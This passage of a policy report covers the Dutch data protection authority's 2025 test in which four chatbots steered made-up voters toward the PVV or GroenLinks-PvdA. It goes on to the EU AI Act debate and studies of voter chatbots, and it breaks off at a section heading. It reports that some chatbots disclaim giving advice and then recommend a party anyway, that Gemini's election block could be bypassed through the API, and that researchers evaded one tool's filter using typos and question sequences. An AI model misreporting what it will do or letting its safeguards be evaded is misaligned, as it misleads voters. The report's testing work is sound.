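# The Dutch regulator's 2025 finding that AI chatbots gave skewed voting advice

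## How the regulator tested four chatbots and what it found

On 21 October 2025, eight days before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published a test of four AI chatbots as sources of voting advice. It had given ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat the political views of made-up voters and asked which parties those voters should choose. The AP had made up voters to match each of the fifteen parties then in parliament, but in more than 56% of cases the first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. The AP told the public not to rely on chatbots when deciding how to vote.

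The four chatbots come from OpenAI, Google, xAI and the French company Mistral. All are general-purpose products that their makers did not design to give voting advice, though anyone can ask them for it. Dutch voters also have dedicated voting aids (*stemhulpen* in Dutch), which are online questionnaires that compare a user's answers to policy statements with the positions of the parties. The AP used the two established voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, as its benchmark.

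### The election, and why a privacy regulator took an interest

The Netherlands held a snap election on 29 October 2025. The PVV had left the governing coalition in June over asylum policy, and the cabinet fell less than two years after the previous election. Dutch voters choose the 150 members of the House of Representatives by proportional representation, and the whole country is in effect one district. A party needs only enough votes for one full seat, about 0.67% of the total, so small parties can survive for decades. Twenty-seven parties stood in 2025, according to *Fact check*, an article by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien for the broadcaster Euronews. The outgoing parliament had 15 parties, and opinion polls gave the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA just over a third of the vote between them, according to Torre News' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* (2025).

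With that many parties, voters who know roughly where they stand still have to choose between similar ones. Several parties share most of their positions with another party, so the choice often depends on the few subjects where the two differ.

Besides protecting personal data, the AP coordinates Dutch oversight of algorithms and AI. One of its departments monitors how these technologies may affect fundamental rights and public values in the Netherlands. The department publishes a periodic report, and the chatbot test appeared as a special issue of it. A later issue, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), explains what prompted the test. Dutch media had reported that people were asking chatbots for voting advice and getting slanted, arbitrary or incorrect answers. Earlier research had found political bias in chatbots and difficulty with nuanced subjects.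 More people were also turning to chatbots for news. The share was 11% among those aged 18 to 34 and 5% in the Dutch population as a whole.

The University of Amsterdam's *Don’t ask AI for election advice* (2025) gives survey results from the LISS panel, a standing panel of Dutch respondents. Among people aged 18 to 34, 17.2% said they were likely to use AI for political advice and another 18.6% said they might. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 5.9% and 9.9%. These answers reflect what people expect to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they did. Still, they suggest that only a minority used AI for political advice in 2025, though more than a third of the youngest adults would at least consider it.

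### How a voting aid turns answers into a match

StemWijzer and Kieskompas each ask the user to agree or disagree with about 30 statements. A typical statement is a concrete proposal, such as that the government should raise or abolish a particular tax. Each tool has a table of every party's position on every statement, which it uses to calculate how closely the user's answers match each party's positions.

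In StemWijzer the arithmetic is mostly counting. The user answers "agree", "disagree" or "neither", and can mark some subjects as especially important, which gives them extra weight. Leaving the weights aside, the score for a party is:

match = (statements on which voter and party give the same answer) ÷ (statements the voter answered)

The tool then ranks the parties by score. Kieskompas offers a five-point scale from full agreement to full disagreement. It also plots the user and the parties on a map, with one axis running from economic left to right and the other from progressive to conservative.

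Suppose that parties A and B take the same side on 24 of the 30 statements and opposite sides on the other six. A voter who answers exactly as party A does will match A on all 30 statements, or 100%, and B on 24, or 80%, so A ranks first. The parties' size and fame don't affect the score. A would still rank first if it had one seat in parliament and B had thirty, or if newspapers wrote about B far more often.

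The AP does not regard this output as advice in the strict sense. In its press release, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), it describes the two tools as offering information about where parties stand relative to one another and which of them best fit the user's preferences. Outsiders can check the readings of party positions and manifestos behind that information. A Utrecht University flyer on communication researcher Bregje Holleman's work also reports that people feel better informed after using one of these tools and are more likely to vote.

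### The test, step by step

The AP's researchers used statements from both voting aids to build voter profiles, made-up sets of answers that each fitted one party's positions. They gave these profiles to the four chatbots and asked for the top three parties to vote for. According to the AP's February 2026 report, they then looked at which parties the chatbots named and whether the advice matched the party the profile was based on.

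This procedure makes it possible to score a chatbot's advice. A profile made from the positions of the Christian Democratic CDA has a correct answer, or at least a best one, whereas nobody knows which party a chatbot should recommend to a real person. If the chatbot puts another party at the top of its three, its first-choice recommendation is counted as a miss. This measure is strict because a chatbot that places the right party second gets no credit, and most of the published figures cover first place only.

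Press reports disagree about the number of profiles. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien give 200 "typical voting profiles" for each party in parliament, which makes 3,000 for 15 parties. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 100 per party, or 1,500 in total. Both could be right if the AP made 100 profiles per party from each of the two voting aids, or 1,500 per aid, but this is a guess that neither article confirms.

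This makes little difference. If each of the four chatbots answered once for each profile, the AP had at least 6,000 first choices to count, and chance alone would shift a share of 56% by only about a point in either direction. The real margin is probably somewhat wider, because this calculation treats every answer as independent, while profiles for the same party resemble each other. It matters more for interpreting the results that each party, large or small, received the same number of profiles, which the Euronews account directly supports.

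### What the chatbots recommended

About 30% of all first-choice recommendations went to the PVV and about 25% to GroenLinks-PvdA, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). These add up to 55%, slightly less than the AP's total of just over 56%, presumably because the news site dropped the decimals. The public accounts indicate roughly how often the chatbots recommended the other parties, without percentages. The table shows what was reported for the eleven parties named in the findings, based on the AP's press release and the reports by DutchNews.nl and Euronews.

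| Party | What kind of party it is | How often the chatbots put it first |
|---|---|---|
| PVV | Far-right, anti-immigration party of Geert Wilders | About 30% |
| GroenLinks-PvdA | Green and Labour alliance, under Frans Timmermans in 2025 | About 25% |
| JA21 | Young conservative party on the right | Surprisingly often |
| D66 | Progressive liberals | Much less often than the top two |
| VVD | Pro-business, conservative liberals | Much less often than the top two |
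| SP | Socialist Party, on the economic left | Much less often than the top two |
| PvdD | Party for the Animals, with an ecological programme | Much less often than the top two |
| CDA | Christian Democrats, in the centre | Almost never |
| BBB | Farmer-Citizen Movement, a party of rural interests | Almost never |
| SGP | Orthodox Protestants | Almost never |
| DENK | Party with much of its support among voters of migrant background | Almost never |

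The most damaging result is in the last four rows. According to the AP's press release, the chatbots hardly ever put these parties first, even when the input exactly matched one party's views. In the earlier example, the voter would score 100% with party A, but the chatbot would recommend another party. A voting aid that counts answers can make this mistake only if two parties have identical positions on every statement.

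Some of the neglected parties were large. A chatbot that almost never recommends the CDA, for example, leaves out a party that won 18 of the 150 seats when the country voted eight days later. D66 finished first in that election, narrowly ahead of the PVV.

The worst of the four chatbots, which the press release does not identify, put the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 80% of cases. This raised the average across all four to 56%, but it does not account for the whole finding. If each chatbot answered the same number of times, the other three put one of these two parties first in about 48% of cases on average (four times 56 is 224; take away 80 and divide the remaining 144 by three).

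### How far this is from an accurate answer

The chatbots put either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56% of cases. The test used the same number of profiles for each of 15 parties, so an accurate voting aid would have put each of these two parties first only for its own profiles. Together, that would be 2 cases in 15, or about 13%. The chatbots' share was more than four times as high.

The same calculation gives a minimum number of misses. With 3,000 profiles, 200 for each party, an average chatbot puts one of the two leading parties, the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, first about 1,680 times. At most 400 of those recommendations can be correct, because only 400 profiles belong to these two parties, so at least 1,280 went to profiles that matched one of the other 13 parties. Those 13 parties account for 2,600 profiles, which means that about half of their made-up voters were directed to one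 of the two leaders instead. The proportion would be the same with 1,500 profiles. It is a lower bound because it leaves out every case in which a chatbot confused, say, the SP with the PvdD, or sent a PVV profile to JA21.

The right comparison for this test is 13%, because the AP's profiles did not mirror the polls. Real voters are not spread evenly over 15 parties, however. In a sample that mirrored the polls, an accurate aid would have put the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first for perhaps a third of voters, roughly the two parties' combined support. The observed 56% is well above that too. Even a chatbot that ignored the profiles and recommended parties in proportion to their popularity would have named these two less often than the four chatbots did.

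### The vacuum-cleaner effect

The misses followed a pattern. The chatbots mostly matched left-wing, progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and right-wing, conservative profiles to the PVV. The AP calls this the vacuum-cleaner effect (*stofzuigereffect*), because on each side of the political landscape one party draws in most of the profiles near it. Each of the fifteen parties should have received an even share of first choices, just under 7%. The PVV received 30%, four and a half times that share, and GroenLinks-PvdA received nearly four times that share.

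The chatbots almost never recommended parties in the political centre, which lost out to both the left and the right, according to the AP's February 2026 report. A chart in the report shows how far, on average, the advice strayed from the underlying party profiles. The AP interprets the results as showing that the chatbots reproduce a more polarised and simplistic version of Dutch politics. "Polarised" here refers to the recommendations, which gathered around one party on the left and one on the right, even though the made-up voters were no more extreme than the 15 parties they were based on.

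Joost van der Burgt, the AP's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that language models are essentially statistical machines that predict missing words or a likely output. If a user's views lean towards one end of the spectrum, he said, it is not so surprising that the model picks a party that fits that end and "seems like a safe choice". He added that such a system can fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues but not all.

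Van der Burgt's description explains fairly precisely why a chatbot can go wrong where a voting aid does not. StemWijzer compares a voter's answers with each party's, statement by statement, so the six answers that separate party A from party B determine which of the two is the better match. A chatbot that works as Van der Burgt describes loses those six answers because it reduces all 30 to little more than a general impression, "left" or "right", and then produces the party name that most often goes with that impression in its training text. The CDA's answers point clearly in neither direction, so the model may have no strong association that leads to its name.

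The explanation is plausible, but the AP could not confirm it because the test recorded only the chatbots' answers and could not trace how they were produced. It fits the results for the SP and the PvdD, which are politically close to the larger and more prominent GroenLinks-PvdA. It is less convincing for the SGP, because an orthodox Protestant party that wants Bible-based government ought to be among the easiest to recognise. If the chatbots missed it, either the statements in the voting aids did not touch on what makes the party distinctive or the chatbots gave very little weight to individual answers.

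The idea that the chatbots recommended the most familiar party on the right fits JA21 worst of all. JA21 had won a single seat at the previous election, and Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien point out that it is a relatively young party with comparatively little media coverage. If familiarity were the whole explanation, JA21 should have fared about as badly as the BBB, which had far more seats and had sat in the outgoing coalition. Instead the chatbots recommended JA21 surprisingly often, so fame in the training data can be only part of the explanation. Perhaps the chatbots matched voters to parties by general impression, and JA21's programme reads much like a standard list of right-wing conservative positions, but nobody has yet shown that this is the reason.

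## The case for keeping chatbots out of voting advice

The AP could warn people against using chatbots for voting advice without explaining why they favoured JA21 over the BBB. Its argument starts with how hard it is for voters to recognise bad advice. Someone who asks a chatbot for a restaurant will find out whether the recommendation was good by eating there, but someone who is given the wrong party may never find out. Because a wrong recommendation reads just like a right one, the AP's researchers could spot the errors only because they knew the right answer beforehand, and real voters don't know it.

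Monique Verdier, the AP's vice-chair, said in its press release that chatbots seem like clever helpers but regularly fail as voting aids. She warned that people may be advised to vote for one party without realising that another would suit them better. In her view, this directly affects "a cornerstone of democracy", the integrity of free and fair elections.

The chatbots' mistakes could damage an election because they favoured the same two parties, which is the vacuum-cleaner effect. People have always voted on bad information, but random mistakes would largely cancel out across millions of voters. Suppose that three in every 100 voters followed a chatbot's first choice. Going by the polls, about two of those three would be better suited to a party other than the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA. If the chatbots misdirected half of such voters to those two parties, as they did in the test, one vote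 in 100 would move to them, or about one and a half of the 150 seats. That shift is small, but big enough to matter in a race as close as the one between D66 and the PVV. The estimate assumes that people vote as the chatbot recommends, which the AP did not test.

### An answer that nobody can trace

Joost van der Burgt, the AP's project manager, called chatbots' lack of transparency a fundamental problem. He told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that neither the AP nor the public nor journalists can work out why a chatbot produces a certain answer, while voting aids are transparent in how they work and reach their results.

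Errors are easier to correct in StemWijzer than in a chatbot. If StemWijzer listed the CDA as opposing a tax that its manifesto supports, anyone could find the entry, point to the page in the manifesto and ask for a correction. Changing the entry would then update every affected score. A chatbot has no such entry to correct. It will give reasons for recommending a party if a user asks, but those reasons are also generated text and may not match the process that produced the recommendation.

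The AP found the skew without looking inside any of the models, since tests from outside can show how often a chatbot errs and in whose favour. But a voter cannot learn from such tests whether her own recommendation was one of the errors, and they give a neglected party like the SGP nothing specific to contest. This part of the AP's case would hold even if chatbots became much more accurate.

The AP also objects to the sources chatbots use, which include training data that nobody can verify and web pages that may be wrong or out of date. A snap election makes this worse. A model trained before the cabinet fell in June could not have been trained on the parties' manifestos for the October election. It had to find them online or rely on what people had written about the parties in earlier years.

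Web sources can also be deliberately false. Pieter Heerma, who became interior minister in early 2026, said in answer to parliamentary questions that experts at a hearing that March had pointed out that disinformation can be used to influence language models (*Vragen van het lid Bikker*, Bikker and Heerma, 2026).

### A fault without a culprit

The AP stressed that the four companies' chatbots were not deliberately biased and attributed their shortcomings to the way chatbots work, according to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). The results support this, because a company that wanted to help the PVV would be unlikely to build a chatbot that recommends GroenLinks-PvdA to a quarter of all made-up voters.

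The absence of intent makes the skew harder to fix. A company could remove a deliberate tilt, but telling a language model to be neutral may not help if the skew comes from how the model turns 30 answers into a party name. In his answers to parliament, Heerma wrote that the output of AI voting aids remains unreliable even with very strict instructions. He cited no test for that claim, which is stronger than the AP's. The AP wrote only that chatbots are not suitable as voting aids at present, and it granted that they can make election information more accessible.

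In February 2026 the AP extended its warning from voting advice to election information in general. It told people not to rely on chatbots for either in the municipal elections that March. Its report cites findings that chatbots gave answers with errors more often than a year earlier and misused sources. The October test, however, had covered only voting recommendations.

### Asking chatbots to refuse

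Verdier called on the companies to prevent people from using their chatbots for voting advice. Van der Burgt told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that when users ask about mental health or how to make improvised weapons, chatbots state clearly that they are not allowed to help, and that "the same sort of mechanism" should apply to voting advice.

His two examples involve different reasons for refusing. A chatbot declines to explain how to build a bomb because a correct answer would be dangerous. With mental health, the worry is that the chatbot will get it wrong and the user won't be able to tell. Voting advice resembles the mental-health case, so concerns about accuracy justify a refusal only while chatbots are unreliable. If a chatbot matched voters to parties as reliably as StemWijzer does, only the objection about transparency would remain.

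For now, though, voters lose little when a chatbot refuses to give voting advice, which is probably the best argument for refusing. The chatbot can link to StemWijzer or Kieskompas, free and better alternatives of a kind that few other refusals can offer. There, the same 30 answers lead to a result that anyone can check.

The companies would still have to decide what counts as advice. A request to rank the parties against a list of political views clearly counts, unlike a question about what the CDA's manifesto proposes on housing. But a user can ask which parties want lower taxes, then which of those want less immigration, and end up with one party without asking for a recommendation. The AP has not published a rule for such cases.

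In its February report, the AP noted that providers had announced measures to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, but that these measures often failed. It asked providers for effective measures but had no legal power to require that chatbots refuse such requests.

### Does the AI Act cover a chatbot that names a party?

The AP also argued that AI systems giving voting advice should meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Providers of such systems have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. A chatbot that almost never recommends the CDA to a voter who agrees with that party on everything would struggle to meet the accuracy requirement.

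The high-risk categories in Annex III of the Act include AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or the way people vote. Systems whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans a campaign's logistics, are exempt. This exception doesn't cover chatbots, since voters read their answers directly. Chatbot voting advice also fits the term "influencing" without much difficulty, because naming a party to someone who has asked how to vote is an attempt to guide that vote.

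The word "intended" makes the category difficult to apply to chatbots. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a voting aid, so on a narrow reading ChatGPT falls outside the category however many people ask it how to vote. The AP stressed that the makers did not develop these chatbots as voting aids, which supports the narrow reading.

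The European Commission has since leaned towards a broader reading in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, presented on 19 May 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads one paragraph as creating a presumption that a broadly marketed, multi-purpose system is intended for high-risk uses, unless its provider has taken clear and coherent steps to exclude those uses across all the relevant documentation. According to the firm, a clause in the terms of service may not be enough.

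European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) sets out which systems the Commission's draft would exclude from the high-risk category. These include general-purpose systems with "sufficient safeguards against a use influencing electoral processes". The draft gives two examples: a chatbot that clearly replies that it cannot give voting advice, and one that offers only neutral, factual information about elections, such as how, when and where to vote.

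If a chatbot escapes the high-risk category because it refuses to give voting advice, a chatbot that readily produces a top three presumably does not. This inference is the AP's best legal support. It also links the AP's legal demand to its practical one, because a company could avoid the high-risk rules for elections by doing what Van der Burgt asked for. A company that wanted to improve its voting advice instead would have to bring a general-purpose product up to the high-risk standard for one use. Most would surely choose to refuse, so the draft favours chatbots that decline to recommend a party over chatbots that give accurate advice.

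StemWijzer probably falls outside the Act, which does not count a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote.

The draft is not binding and would not be even in final form, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. On the text of the Act alone, the narrow reading is at least as natural as the broad one. The claim that ChatGPT or Grok is a high-risk system when it recommends a party is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

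### What the makers of the models already owe

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models, the technology underneath the chatbots. All of them must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Heerma relied on these duties in his answers to parliament, writing that providers have their own responsibility to prevent bias and distortion and to limit systemic risks, and that the European AI Office already supervises this. The office is part of the Commission, which gained the power to fine these companies only in August 2026, five months after his answer.

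A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI, the maker of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter and has to show by other means that it meets the rest of its duties. This makes little difference for voting advice, because that chapter is the one that covers systemic risks.

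It is doubtful, however, that skewed voting advice counts as a systemic risk. The Act uses the term for risks that come specifically from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, but the AP found a weakness in the chatbots, which could not tell similar parties apart. The code lists harmful manipulation as a risk but defines it as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, and the AP had ruled out intent. Signatories must also consider other risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, which might include skewed voting advice, though no provision requires a chatbot to match voters to the right party.

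### High-risk rules postponed to December 2027

When the AP published its test, the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Less than a month later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them. The AP objected in its February report that a pause would prolong the uncertainty and that providers would feel less urgency to prepare.

The postponement went through anyway, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the rules for systems listed in Annex III, which include those that influence elections, will not apply until 2 December 2027.

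### The Dutch government's response

Heerma accepted the AP's assessment, calling the growing use of chatbots as voting aids a worrying development in a letter to parliament on 4 March 2026, *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen* (Heerma, 2026). His ministry had by then spoken about reliable election information with OpenAI and with Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude was not in the AP's test. It had also met Google, though as an online platform, and reconfirmed that Google's search engine would refer people to the government's election website. The letter lists no talks with xAI or Mistral.

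Heerma already had questions from parliament to answer when he sent that letter. Mirjam Bikker of the ChristenUnie, a small Christian party, had submitted them on 20 February after news reports about faulty AI voting aids for the municipal elections. She asked what the government had done with the AP's findings and whether it thought that was enough. Heerma replied on 13 March that he had begun talks with the chatbot companies partly because of the AP's report, but he did not say whether he thought that was enough.

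Bikker also asked who in the Netherlands was responsible for enforcement. Heerma answered that no Dutch body currently had the power to act against AI voting aids that fail to inform voters reliably, transparently and understandably. The bill to organise Dutch supervision under the AI Act was still being prepared. He said national law gave him too little basis to regulate the use of other chatbots as voting aids, so he would rely on talking to the companies and making voters aware of the risks, and would raise the matter with the Commission. He advised voters to treat a voting aid as only one source and also to follow debates, read manifestos and talk to other people.

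Heerma went no further because, he explained, the government has to stay neutral in the debate around elections and had never taken a role in voting aids or tried to influence them. His own position shows why this argument is serious. He belongs to the CDA, one of the parties that the chatbots almost never put first, so it would probably have been among the parties to benefit if he had ordered the companies to change their recommendations. A rule that chatbots must refuse all voting advice would be easier to reconcile with neutrality, since it wouldn't move any party up the ranking, but Heerma did not propose one.

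Heerma said he was examining whether the government could and should help safeguard the reliability and transparency of voting aids, and he promised to report back in his evaluation of the municipal elections. That evaluation, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026), reached parliament on 2 July 2026. It devotes one short paragraph to AI voting advice and sets no rule. Heerma wrote that the government's role needed more clarity and that he was studying how to build democratic values more firmly into AI applications, and would consult the AP among others. He wanted to pay attention to opportunities, such as wider participation, as well as to manipulation and distorted information.

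A footnote lists the promise to Bikker as fulfilled, although the question she was promised an answer to was still being studied. The paragraph also opens with the claim that voters were using AI voting aids more often. The only source for this is the AP's press release of October 2025, in which the AP asserted the same trend, but its test measured what chatbots recommend, not how many people ask them. The next Dutch elections, for the provinces and the water boards, are on 17 March 2027, more than eight months before the high-risk rules begin to apply.

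## The AI firms' response and the case for chatbots as a help to voters

Until those rules apply, the companies largely decide for themselves whether their chatbots name a party. Early reporting on the AP's finding gives little idea of how they reacted. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien quote the AP and several researchers but none of the four companies. Firstpost's *Don’t let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), which relays Politico's report, does not include a reply from any of them either. Neither article mentions asking the companies for comment, so the lack of replies is not evidence that they refused. Their earlier promises and conduct are easier to trace, at least in Google's case.

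### Promises about elections, and what chatbots did

In December 2023 Google said it would stop Gemini from answering some questions about elections. American testers reported in the Las Vegas Sun in March 2024 that Gemini still gave long, confident and often wrong answers, some of which referred to polling places that did not exist. They also tested Mistral's model Mixtral, and Mistral did not respond to their requests for comment.

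By the German state elections later that year, Google's Gemini chatbot was extremely effective at blocking election questions in the browser, according to AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems. Gemini still answered them through the API, which software developers use, and 45% of those answers were inaccurate before the votes in Thuringia and Saxony. The figure rose to 60% before the vote in Brandenburg.

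A company can therefore make a chatbot refuse, as Van der Burgt asked. But a year later Gemini was among the four chatbots that recommended parties to the AP's made-up voters. Google may have loosened the block, or the AP may have reached the model by a route the block did not cover.

Companies generally design chatbots to avoid expressing political opinions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026). xAI is a partial exception because it trained Grok not to avoid being "politically incorrect", as the independent writer Marie Erikson points out in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026). But even a strictly neutral chatbot could give voting advice, since it can match a voter's stated views to a party without expressing a political opinion.

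Chatbots were still giving voting advice in 2026. Erikson found that ChatGPT and Claude often say they cannot do so and then suggest a party or candidate anyway. Before the Welsh parliamentary election that May, BBC Wales asked several popular chatbots how particular voters should vote and got inaccurate and confusing details, Summer reported in *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*.

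This fits the AP's complaint that the providers' measures often fail. A disclaimer does little for a voter who gets a recommendation in the next sentence. It may not help the company much either. Under the Commission's draft, a clear refusal would keep a chatbot out of the high-risk category, but a disclaimer followed by the name of a party is hardly a clear refusal.

### What voting aids leave unexplained

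The case for chatbots begins with the trouble people have understanding voting aids. *In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people thought aloud while filling in a voting aid. They had trouble understanding about one statement in five. Given a proposal to raise VAT, for example, some did not know what VAT was, and others did not know the current rate or why anyone would want to raise it.

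Users rarely look these things up. They guess or choose the neutral answer, so their answers may mean very little, even though StemWijzer's arithmetic is transparent. StemWijzer compares a neutral answer with the parties' positions like any other, so someone who clicks "neither" because she doesn't understand a statement gets a different score from someone who skips it. In the earlier example, only six statements separated party A from party B, so a voter who guesses on six can easily end up with the wrong party.

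A chatbot can explain a term and answer follow-up questions at whatever level the user needs. This might be most helpful to people whom existing voting aids serve badly. Those aids tend to attract users who are young, educated and already interested in politics.

### Zhu's study of a chatbot before the European election

Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, and his colleagues tested a chatbot for voters in the week before Germany's European Parliament election of June 2024. The chatbot, described in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025), ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with special instructions but no database of party programmes. It first invited users to ask anything about the election. It then asked for their views on up to ten policy statements, explained how their answers compared with the positions of parties they had picked, and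 finally ranked those parties.

The researchers recruited 331 German citizens through a paid research platform and later interviewed ten of them. The median session lasted about ten minutes. Participants gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 when asked whether they now understood the political landscape better.

Participants without a university degree were more likely to report a large gain than those with a master's degree or higher (odds ratio 1.97). If half of those with a master's or higher rated their gain at 5 or above, about two thirds of those without a degree would have done so. Adding age to the model left the estimate unchanged, but it was no longer statistically significant. A favourable attitude to AI was a stronger predictor than education, with an odds ratio of about 3.

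The study had no comparison group, so these numbers cannot show that people learned more from the chatbot than they would have from reading a leaflet for ten minutes. The sample was also poorly suited to testing whether chatbots reach people whom voting aids miss, because 88% of participants had already used Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's main voting aid. The researchers put the figure for German voters at 37%.

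Participants were also fairly left-wing on average, and those further to the right were more likely to think the chatbot biased. Each step to the right on an eleven-point scale multiplied the odds by 1.32, so five steps multiplied them by about four. The researchers asked participants how accurate the chatbot seemed rather than checking its answers. One interviewee had taken its recommendations at face value and realized only after the interviewer mentioned possible errors that the chatbot had echoed their own opinions and never disagreed.

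### Explaining parties and recommending one

Zhu told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that asking ChatGPT how to vote was "a hard no" for someone with no idea whom to choose, and that users should ask about parties rather than ask for recommendations. He saw promise in AI as a way to teach voters about politics, but was less confident about ChatGPT and other existing products.

His data support the distinction better than the design of his chatbot, which ended by ranking parties. Only 39% of participants responded to all ten statements, so the reported benefits must come largely from the explanations. Of the 555 messages the researchers sorted from the open part of the conversation, 31% concerned a particular party and 23% a particular topic. Only 17 fell into a miscellaneous group, which included questions such as "How should I decide whom to vote for?" People who can ask anything about an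 election seem to ask mostly what parties stand for, at least when the chatbot opens by inviting questions.

Erikson would also keep the recommendations. She argues that manifestos and voting aids take some prior knowledge to use well, whereas many people already have a chatbot at hand and can ask it anything without fear of being judged. She criticises the blanket ban on chatbot voting advice that Brazil's electoral court imposed in March 2026. She proposes instead that companies adopt policies to limit bias and error, and submit both the policies and the advice to independent audits. News media would report the results, which would give companies a reason to improve.

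The AP's test was in effect such an audit, and the press reported it widely. It is unclear whether this pushes companies to give better advice, and the failures in Wales seven months later are not encouraging. An audit also does not resolve the AP's objection about transparency.

It is safer for a chatbot to explain party positions than to recommend a party, because a voter can check a claim about the CDA's housing policy in its manifesto but can't look up whether the CDA suits her best. Explanations can still influence votes, however. If a chatbot gets the CDA's housing policy wrong, the party can lose a voter even if the chatbot never recommends a party.

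### The Tilburg chatbot, with answers written by people

Naomi Kamoen and Christine Liebrecht of Tilburg University have built a chatbot that cannot invent anything. It is meant to inform, not advise, Liebrecht says in Univers' *Asking AI which political party to vote for?*. The chatbot appears beside the statements in a voting aid, with buttons that explain a term, describe the current situation or give the arguments for and against. Users can also type a question, which software classifies to select an answer that the researchers wrote and checked beforehand. Each side of an issue gets the same number of arguments, up to three.

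Kamoen and colleagues tested it in three experiments. The first two took place before the Dutch election of November 2023, with 93 students in a laboratory and 144 people the researchers approached in places such as hairdressers and tattoo shops. Some participants used a copy of StemWijzer without its usual explanations, and the rest used the same copy with the chatbot added.

The students with the chatbot gave neutral answers or skipped statements in 13.6% of cases, against 18.8% for the other group, a difference of one or two statements in a list of 30. They also rated their knowledge higher, at 4.7 out of 7 against 4.1, but both groups got about three of seven factual questions right. The second experiment produced the same gap between felt and actual knowledge, which matters for Zhu's study because it measured only felt knowledge. Less politically sophisticated users, whom the researchers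 defined by education and interest in politics, did not benefit more than others.

In the third experiment, before the European election of June 2024, 159 people used either the chatbot or a version with clickable explanations on the page, like those the real StemWijzer already offers. The researchers found no difference in how useful people thought the tools were or in how much they knew afterwards. People with the clickable version looked up background, arguments and party positions two or three times as often. So the explanations seem to be what helps, and a chatbot is only one way to deliver them. This weakens the case for adding a chatbot to StemWijzer more than the case for adding one to Kieskompas, which typically shows only the statements.

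The chatbot handled typed questions poorly, answering 48% correctly in the first experiment and 27.5% in the third. The Tilburg researchers accepted this weakness in exchange for control. A modern language model would understand far more of what people type, so we can infer little about ChatGPT from these figures.

The two approaches can be combined. In *Enhancing Voting Advice Applications*, Van Veggel, Kamoen and Liebrecht (2026) suggest that a language model could draft explanations from party programmes, which people would check before voters see them. Most of the local politicians they interviewed in two large Dutch municipalities accepted some use of AI if the information was accurate, neutral and clearly sourced. The paper also describes a German prototype with a filter that catches requests for a vote recommendation and returns a fixed reply, though such filters still need work.

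### Wahl.Chat and the Dortmund test

Wahl.Chat gave its language model more freedom. Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers launched it before the German federal election of February 2025 as an alternative to Wahl-O-Mat. Users could ask where a party stood on an issue such as climate change, and the chatbot answered from the party's manifesto. Schimpf told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the chatbot would tell users if the manifesto did not cover a point. His team also instructed it to present claims as the party's, not as fact, and added a function that checked those claims against the internet. Schimpf acknowledged that the system was still probabilistic and that a determined user could push it towards bias.

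This design addresses the AP's complaint about unverifiable sources, but it did not make the answers reliable. TU Dortmund University's *TU Team Investigates Error Susceptibility of AI Voting Aids* (2025) reports that nine researchers compared Wahl.Chat's answers with the positions the parties had supplied on the 38 statements in Wahl-O-Mat. In nearly 400 checks, the chatbot deviated from the party's position about 25% of the time and gave the exact opposite about 6% of the time. Its answers could also change from day to day. The Greens supported abolishing the EU's extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars, but Wahl.Chat described them as opposed on one occasion and neutral on another.

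At these rates, a voter who asked about all 38 statements for one party would get nine or ten deviations, including two reversals. A party can take a position in Wahl-O-Mat that is not in its manifesto, and a chatbot limited to the manifesto would then be right to find no position. This may account for some of the milder deviations, but not for the reversals.

A second tool, wahlweise.info, did much worse, with deviations in 54% of the checks. Its answers described the SPD, the German Social Democrats, as opposed to further military support for Ukraine, which the party favoured. The researchers also got past the tool's filter against extremist topics with deliberate typos and a particular sequence of questions.

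Language models have improved a great deal since early 2025, and they might well do better on the same test today. But the result shows that giving a model the right documents was not enough to make it report them correctly.

### The Dutch AI voting aids of February 2026

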